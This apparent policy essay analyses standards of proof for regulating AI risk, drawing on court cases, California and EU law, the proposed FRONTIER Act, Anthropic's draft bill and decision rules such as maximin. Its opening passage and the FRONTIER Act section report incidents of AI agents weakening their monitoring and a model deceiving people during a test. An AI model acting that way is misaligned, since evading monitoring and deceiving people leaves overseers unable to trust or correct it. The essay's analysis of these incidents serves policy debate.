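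The cases of agents weakening their monitoring also don't show that an agent can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. That demonstration would have raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold.

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Nineteen cases in 10 million tasks would be about one in 500,000, while 19 in 10,000 would be about one in 500. A company might also publish more cases because it is looking harder. Someone who insists on a rate before believing that AI is dangerous, but accepts "millions of people use it safely" without one, would be demanding evidence selectively.

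OpenAI found these problems, as opponents of AI rules expect developers to do. But the Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Noticing a harm in June does little to help its victims protect themselves if they learn of it three months later.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that an Anthropic model had acted deceptively towards people outside a cybersecurity test. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so the incident is a poor guide to how often the public version would behave this way. But the model deceived real people, so the result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of an unrealistic test. The incident supports Yudkowsky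 and Soares's advice to look at how systems behave in unusual situations, though not their prediction that such systems would kill everyone.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a harsher verdict than OpenAI gave on its own agents. Neither verdict is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A major reason Patel changed his forecast in November was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. For deceptive incidents like these to change the larger argument, Barnett and colleagues would need to say what rate of deception by agents would make them more worried, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need to say what rate would make them less worried.

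## Where laws set the standard of proof

Barnett and Yudkowsky can disagree for years about what evidence would settle their dispute, but judges have to decide cases and officials have to decide whether to issue rules. Laws therefore specify who must supply the evidence, how strong it must be and who loses if it is missing. Part of the standard used in American courts comes directly from Popper.

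### Falsifiability as a legal test

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their families sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human studies. The lower courts applied a test from 1923 and rejected this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods behind it.

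In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether scientific testimony is reliable. It suggested asking whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method errs, what standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Justice Harry Blackmun supported the question about testing by quoting Popper on falsifiability.

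Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that the 1923 test no longer applied, but wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by saying that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability. He suspected that some judges would be too, and did not want them to become "amateur scientists".

The philosopher Susan Haack later raised a more basic problem. A judge needs to decide whether to trust an expert's method, and Popper's philosophy is poorly suited to that question because he denied that evidence can make a theory probable. The Court's question about error rates addresses the method's trustworthiness without relying on Popper.

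When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the families lost again. California law required them to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused the defects, and the court reasoned that the drug would have to more than double the risk. If 10 babies in 1,000 have a defect without a drug and 15 in 1,000 have one with it, the drug accounts for 5 of the 15 cases, so there is a 33% chance that it caused the defect in any one of those 15 children. The chance passes 50% only when the rate with the drug exceeds 20 in 1,000, which is double the rate without it.

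A regulator could sensibly restrict a drug that raises the risk of birth defects by 50%, even though no injured child could win a lawsuit on that evidence alone. The court decides whether a company should pay for a particular injury, while the regulator tries to prevent future injuries. Someone who demands courtroom proof of causation before supporting a preventive AI rule is therefore applying a standard designed for another purpose.

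### How evenly judges applied it

In *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000), the law professor Michael Risinger examined how courts used the new test. Civil defendants, often companies, usually succeeded when they challenged the other side's experts, while criminal defendants almost never succeeded. The government won all but six of 67 federal appeals over its expert evidence.

If anything, courts should be stricter with prosecutors' scientific evidence, because a wrongful conviction can take away decades of someone's freedom and the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Better science is unlikely to explain the difference. A 2009 review by the US National Academy of Sciences found that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

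The figures probably exaggerate the imbalance. A convicted defendant can appeal, but the government cannot appeal an acquittal, so appeals courts see few cases in which a trial judge excluded the prosecution's expert and the defendant was acquitted.

Later studies give little sign that the test made criminal courts stricter. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues (2002) examined almost 700 criminal appeals and found that *Daubert* had not changed how often judges admitted experts. In *The Myth of the Reliability Test* (2018), Brandon Garrett and Chris Fabricant surveyed hundreds of state criminal cases and found that courts had largely neglected the rule's language about reliability. But *Judging Firearms Evidence*, by Garrett and others, found that judges became more willing to limit testimony matching bullets to guns after scientists published critical reviews. In December 2023, an amendment to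 the federal rule also made explicit that whoever offers an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

So a written standard does not prevent selective demands. Civil and criminal judges were applying the same words.

### Lead in petrol and benzene at work

American courts have also had to decide how much evidence a regulator needs before acting on an uncertain harm. Two decisions from the 1970s and 1980s still define the main options.

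In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Large amounts of lead were known to be poisonous, but people also took it in from food, water and paint, and nobody could say how much harm the lead in exhaust did. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that this wording required proof of actual harm.

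The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the EPA by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a small chance of a great harm can count as a danger. This is the logic behind the action threshold. He added that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." The EPA could not act on a hunch, but it could draw rational conclusions from incomplete data. Congress endorsed this approach in 1977 with the phrase "reasonably be anticipated to endanger", which the EPA later applied to greenhouse gases.

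The rule then helped to test the claim behind it. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the fall in the lead used in petrol. The EPA could not have obtained this evidence by delaying the rule, because the evidence depended on cutting the lead in petrol.

The benzene case had the opposite outcome. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1, on the assumption that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe. OSHA did not estimate how many workers would get leukaemia at the old limit.

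The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA did not need certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

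OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's example. In 1987 it adopted the same limit the Court had rejected. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that benzene exposure above that limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually kill between 30 and 490 people. The wide range reflects how uncertain such extrapolations are. But requiring an estimate was not unreasonable in itself, since otherwise OSHA could have imposed expensive rules against trivial risks.

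The benzene decision separates the size of a risk from how sure an agency must be about it. People arguing about AI often confuse the two. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying that way, which is the level of risk Stevens thought might be significant. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the chance of existential catastrophe at about that level. But under the benzene standard, an agency would also need evidence that the risk was probably at least that large, and forecasters' guesses might not be enough.

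### Gold Standard Science

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to practise "Gold Standard Science". The order lists nine requirements, including that research be reproducible, open about its errors and "structured for falsifiability of hypotheses".

Read literally, the falsifiability requirement rules out very little. It concerns how researchers frame their hypotheses, and a forecast for 2100 is falsifiable even though no one can test it in time to inform a decision. The order also requires agencies to weigh evidence by its quality and relevance, which allows them to consider evidence that falls short of a decisive test.

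The order's rule about unlikely scenarios could matter more. Agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios only where the law requires it or they are "otherwise pertinent" to the decision. Its example is fisheries officials who used a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale, although they thought it was "very likely" wrong. The restrictions they proposed could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery, and an appeals court overturned their opinion.

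An agency that leaves out a rare disaster because it is unlikely in effect counts its expected harm as zero, though it is fair to object to treating a worst case as the forecast. The exception for "pertinent" scenarios would let an agency include such a disaster, but it is vague enough that another agency could leave it out.

The order's effect therefore depends largely on who interprets it. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee to oversee alleged violations. Critics fear that this will let politics into science, as Daniel (2025) reports in *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, answered that people appointed to represent the public should help direct taxpayer-funded research.

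The order seems to have changed less than its language suggested. Kratsios issued instructions that June, and the White House's *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science* gave agencies 60 days to report on how they were complying. According to Daniel, the plans from NASA, the National Institutes of Health and others mostly continued or expanded existing policies. The National Science Foundation said scientists would need "cultural change" before they treated negative results as worthwhile. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed this.

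Maryam Zaringhalam, a former White House science official, accused the administration of breaking its own rules, citing the Energy Department's report on climate change, which she said had not gone through regular peer review. If she is right, the administration applied the standards in its own order selectively.

The order also has a large exemption. For military, foreign, national security and homeland security matters, each agency head has "sole and exclusive discretion" over whether the rules apply. Secrecy justifies withholding some data, and a separate clause already protects sensitive information, but secrecy doesn't justify letting officials ignore uncertainty. Analysts who explained away missing evidence before the Iraq war needed the kind of scepticism that the order asks of other agencies.

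The order does not mention AI, and no agency is known to have used it to decide an AI question. But it covers all agency decisions that use science, so it would normally apply to federal AI rules.

### What AI developers have to show

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put much of the burden on developers. They would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and assess before release whether it could cause or help to cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. But the attorney general would have had to prove any alleged violation in court.

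While legislators were amending SB 1047, Anthropic proposed shifting more of the bill's enforcement to after a disaster. The LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* discusses the proposal, which called for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and for holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes". Anthropic reasoned that catastrophes were still hypothetical and that developers were still working out how to prevent them. Uncertainty about the best precautions is a good reason not to write them into law, but a weaker reason to wait for harm before enforcing the law, particularly if the harm is more than the company could pay for.

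California's next attempt, SB 53, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic endorsed it, citing the "trust but verify" approach that Newsom's expert group had recommended.

SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable risk. A company with lax standards can comply by publishing them and following them. But the company has to state in advance what it would treat as dangerous, so outsiders can notice if it changes that threshold when a profitable model crosses it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in several American states and abroad, in favor of publishing such frameworks.

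The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm to the public or the economy, if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption. Unless the rebuttal succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission can demand further precautions if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and can have a model withdrawn where necessary.

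This presumption is open to Newsom's objection that smaller models may be just as dangerous, but it settles who has to produce evidence when evidence is scarce. The details are less settled. A code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts.

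In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier, who would report on them at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

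This comes close to writing the comparison of expected gains and losses into law. Verifiers would also need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the two sides in the 2023 study gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 150. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

Licensing limits this problem, since the government could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe. But revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, praises the bill for letting verifiers compete and improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. Some in the industry worry instead that audits will be too strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI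 regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier version.

Developers would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the earlier version, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. One of these is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". That phrase leaves much room for interpretation. When OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring in 2026, the company said the behaviour might be "benign", so it could have argued that it had nothing to report.

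### Who must prove that a model should be stopped

The sharpest disagreement is about emergencies. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage, but the two bills differ on who must convince whom.

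| Measure | Who must show what | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, that it has taken reasonable care against critical harm | The state attorney general, who must prove any violation in court | Before training and release; incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 53 (in force) | The developer, that it follows its own published framework | The public and the state | Before release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
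| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer, that it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | The European Commission | Notice within two weeks; incidents without undue delay |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The largest developers, that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed verifier | At least every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The government, that "adequate evidence" supports the order | The Commerce Department itself, then a court | After the model is suspended |
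| Anthropic's draft, emergency orders | The government, that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | A federal judge | Before the model is blocked |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a preliminary determination that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The suspension would end within 45 days unless the Secretary issued a final order based on full written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings.

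The hearing is the weak point, because the Secretary bears the burden of proof but also decides whether the evidence is adequate. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the suspension until a final order replaced it. Even then, a judge could overturn the final order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary, a deferential test much like the one the appeals court used in the case on lead in petrol.

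Anthropic's draft would instead have the Commerce Department make its case to the federal district court in Washington. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

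This would put judges in the position that Rehnquist feared. A judge would have to decide whether a new kind of AI system was about to cause a disaster, probably after hearing experts from each side contradict each other. The developer could also use *Daubert* to ask whether anyone had tested the government's method of predicting catastrophe and how often it was wrong. The government may have no good answers if the catastrophe has never happened before. Judges often relax the rules of evidence in emergencies and when there is no jury, but these would still be natural questions to ask.

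It is also unclear how likely a harm must be to count as a foreseeable and imminent risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will help somebody kill 10,000 people next month. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but the attack probably won't happen. A judge who required proof that the attack was more likely than not would allow the model's release, while one who considered a 10% chance an imminent risk would block it.

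### The argument over Anthropic's draft

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a defense of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government. Cimino argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Workplace safety law does work somewhat like this, in that officials ask a court to stop an imminent danger, and the court can act for a few days without first notifying the employer.

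Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to stop the model before arguing the case. He also worries that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator chosen by the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

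Abuse is a real concern, though. Mowshowitz says the government's improvised action against one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, damaged relations with American allies. LawAI criticises the government for a hurried response that relied on powers not designed for advanced AI and gave the company no due process. Both want legislation instead. A company treated this way has good reason to want a judge involved, but a judge who reviewed a suspension within days would also protect the company, while keeping the model out of use during the dispute.

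Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that under Anthropic's draft, the judge must consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it available would harm anyone. His objection still has some force even if the judge would already have considered that harm in deciding whether the risk was imminent. A threat to 60 people and a threat to 60 million would both pass that test, and the judge should weigh them very differently against the harm a shutdown would cause.

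Critics also complain that the harm thresholds are too high. TechSpot wrote sarcastically that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage apparently don't matter. Cimino replied that the figures came from California law and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

The thresholds do not seem too high for shutting down a whole model. If a model earns $50 billion a year, a 45-day suspension costs about $6 billion in revenue, which is roughly what its users lose. If the suspension halves the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance of that disaster is above about 1.2%. But if the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the suspension costs more than it could save.

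The critics have a better case when the government restricts only part of what a model does. Blocking the model's most dangerous biology features might cost 1% as much, or about $60 million. If that halved the risk of a $1 billion loss, it would be worthwhile if the original probability of the loss was at least about 12%. It could also be worthwhile for losses well below $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act allows such partial restrictions, but not for harms below the threshold.

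Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that escape containment. But he argues that the draft is too rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Both bills would also override some state laws on the most advanced AI, so if the federal standard were too weak, states could do little to make up for it.

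### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on 23 July and was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that House committees had approved 11 other AI-related measures or packages, but none had reached the House floor. That month Semafor described a separate Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

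Anthropic's draft has not reached that stage. The company promised in October to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone further than intended by turning the company's ideas into a complete document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He called the draft's language on state laws too broad but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

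## Standards for acting before a claim can be tested

A judge deciding whether to stop an AI model cannot wait to see whether it causes a disaster. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for such decisions, each of which works well in some cases and gives absurd answers in others.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under this principle, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

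The principle rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay, but little else. A government can still postpone a measure because it costs too much, and the principle doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. But people did use uncertainty as an excuse, including in the long campaign against climate rules.

The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, sets out a strong version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would forbid most precautions too, because they also raise threats of harm. Closing nuclear plants, for example, can lead utilities to burn more coal. Applied to AI, the strong version would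 forbid both releasing a medical model that terrorists might misuse and withholding it, since patients might die waiting. Sunstein argued that people find the principle helpful only because they overlook one of the two risks.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tried to fix the principle by requiring anyone who uses it to first state how serious a harm must be and how much evidence for it is needed, then apply the same conditions to the side effects of the remedy. Suppose the condition is a scientifically plausible way of causing mass death. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bioweapon passes easily, because its main side effect is inconvenience to some biologists. A worldwide ban on advanced AI that nuclear powers enforced by threatening one another might fail, because nuclear war is also a plausible cause of mass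 death. Steel's version can still be abused, since someone could choose a condition that the danger barely meets and the side effect narrowly misses. It works better if people set the condition before they know which measures it will allow.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to take precautions against human extinction from AI, partly because of the right to life. It starts from general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", which is too weak a premise because the risk that a rule will backfire is also above zero. The argument needs something like Steel's condition about evidence.

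### Choosing the best worst case

Sunstein proposed a narrower anti-catastrophe principle. Under it, people who face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign probabilities should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule economists call maximin, while still paying attention to cost.

Tokson recommends maximin for AI, but also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the lost benefits of AI outweigh its harms. That comparison is incompatible with maximin, which is based only on the worst outcomes.

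In 1975, the economist John Harsanyi gave the classic objection to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, someone with a dull job in New York would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago because the flight might crash. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. The air traveller has good statistics on crashes, so the rule does not apply.

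AI may meet the first two conditions for using maximin, but the third, that people care little about what they would give up, is doubtful. A person with an incurable disease, for example, cares a great deal about faster medical research. Whether maximin suits AI therefore depends partly on how much people value such benefits.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The main alternative is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best expected value, which is the reasoning behind the action threshold. This method includes benefits as well as dangers, but an extreme outcome can dominate the calculation even when it is unlikely.

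In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the reward until even a minuscule chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet. The same reasoning can apply to warnings. Suppose a stranger says that a trillion future people will die unless someone pays $1,000. If the listener gives this a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. Paying then appears to save lives at an expected $1 each, so anyone with a sufficiently extreme story can make a stronger case for money than a hospital can.

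One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But a government facing 1,000 independent dangers, each with a probability of 0.9 in a million, would then ignore all of them, even though the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 1,100.

Most estimates of AI catastrophe are far above any such cutoff. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gave a probability of about one in a thousand, so it is wrong to dismiss the whole subject as a Pascal's mugging. But the problem can still arise with individual measures. Suppose a $10 million grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people. It would save eight lives on average, at $1.25 million each, which is less than US regulators are routinely willing to spend per life. If the chance is one in a trillion, the cost is $1.25 billion per life. Someone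 who has no evidence favouring one probability over the other should not base a decision on either.

### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Governments can also look for policies that do well whichever estimate is right. The table compares three invented policies against a possible $10 trillion loss, using a sceptic's probability of 0.1% and a worried person's 20%. The last two columns show each policy's cost plus the expected loss that remains.

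| Policy | Cost | Fraction of the risk removed | Total if the probability is 0.1% | Total if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | none | $10 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Testing and reporting | $0.5 billion | one tenth | $9.5 billion | $1,800.5 billion |
| Strict licensing | $100 billion | one half | $105 billion | $1,100 billion |

Testing and reporting is better than no rule on both the sceptic's and the worried person's estimates, so they can support it without agreeing about the danger. But their shared support is a poor argument for doing nothing more. Someone who wanted to minimise the largest possible mistake would choose licensing, because choosing testing instead costs about $700 billion if the worried person is right, while licensing wastes about $95 billion if the sceptic is right.

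The cheap policy becomes more attractive if its results show which estimate is closer before the government has to decide about licensing.

### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for if its result could change the decision and would arrive in time. Suppose a new AI model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would cause $100 billion of damage, and a restriction costing $20 billion would prevent all of it. A test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

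Without the test, the government should restrict the model, because the restriction costs $20 billion and the expected damage without it is $30 billion. With the test, the government needs to restrict the model only if the model fails. The chance of failure is 34%, so the restriction costs $6.8 billion on average. There is also a 3% chance that the model is dangerous but passes, which adds $3 billion of expected damage. The total is $9.8 billion, which is $10.2 billion less than the cost of restricting the model without testing it, so the government should be willing to pay up to $10.2 billion for the test.

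| Choice | Expected cost, excluding the price of the test |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $30 billion |
| Restrict the model now | $20 billion |
| Test first, if no damage can happen during the test | $9.8 billion |
| Test first, if a dangerous model has a 50% chance of doing its damage during the test | $20.6 billion |
| Test under a temporary restriction that costs $2 billion | $11.8 billion |

Even if a test is free, waiting for its result is worse than acting at once when a dangerous model has more than about a 47% chance of doing its damage before the result arrives. A temporary restriction avoids this problem, much as stockpiling the swine flu vaccine in 1976 would have let officials wait while keeping the option to vaccinate.

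A poor test can be worthless. If a test caught only 60% of dangerous models and wrongly failed 40% of safe ones, a model that passed would still have a 22% chance of being dangerous. The restriction is worthwhile above 20%, so the government would restrict the model whether it passed or failed.

AI companies have already had trouble testing risks quickly enough. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A slow trial can still be useful if it shows how scores on quick tests relate to how much a model helps people in practice, because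 researchers can then use newer models' scores to estimate how much those models would help.

### Rules that gather evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it cannot justify postponing a rule that would improve that understanding.

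Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, including registering the most advanced systems with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, documenting how to shut a system down, and protecting whistleblowers. These goals would also let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. At present, companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that must assess and record its risks cannot protect itself by leaving them out of writing.

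One objection to the 15 goals is that they would burden developers. Proponents reply that such rules are usually much lighter than restrictions, and that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. This is less reassuring for smaller companies, which made no such promises. Another objection is that gathering information will lead to stricter rules later. Proponents reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is a good answer if the information is balanced. But incident reports contain only bad news, so a regulator should also collect the number of tasks that AI systems complete without trouble.

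Casper and colleagues are less careful about costs than about risks. They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" without estimating it. They are probably right if registration takes only a few days of paperwork. But a two-month delay for an outside assessment would cost about $8 billion in revenue if the model earns $50 billion a year. Supporters and opponents of a rule requiring such assessments should both have to estimate its cost.

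The distinction also helps answer Governor Newsom's objection to laws that cover only the most expensive models. A crude threshold is easier to defend for registration than for a ban, because registration applied to a harmless model only creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a ban would deprive people of a useful product.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also recommend rules that generate evidence, including incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They warn that the opportunity to act may not last, and use the internet as an example. In the 1970s, academics warned that the complexity of operating systems made them hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. Policymakers dealt with such incidents one at a time while the underlying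 weaknesses became harder to remove.

The example shows that waiting can mean missing an easy fix, but not how often this happens. Bommasani and colleagues chose a case in which the early warnings were right. Stricter security might also have slowed the spread of the internet by an amount nobody can now measure.

### Commitments that depend on a test

A company or government can also decide in advance how it will respond to a certain test result. Anthropic made such commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a stated level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time.

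In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic later called the decision precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes software that screens questions and answers about these weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop thieves from copying the model. The company acknowledged that the software might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

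Failure to rule out a danger was enough to justify acting here because the safeguards were narrow, affordable and easy to reverse. It would not be enough to justify an expensive or permanent measure.

Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. It said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It dropped the commitment to pause but, as GovAI points out, did not lower its existing safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

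Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains a narrower commitment to delay. It applies if the company has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The original commitment depended only on evidence about Anthropic's own model. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a competitor will soon match it.

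The company reasons that if careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. This may well be right, but it is a forecast about a situation that the company acknowledges in its policy has not yet arisen. Anyone who accepts this forecast as a reason to relax a precaution should not reject forecasts of catastrophe merely because they are untested.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, answers that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. If so, the original promise was weaker than many people assumed. Putting such a commitment into law would make it harder to abandon when its trigger came close, but also harder to correct if the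 trigger was badly chosen.

Someone also needs to check that a company is keeping its commitments. Anthropic ran contractor chats without its bioweapon filters for 11 months and disclosed this in its August risk report, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Safeguards can also be too strict. Also in August, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms, though it still barred work in fields such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

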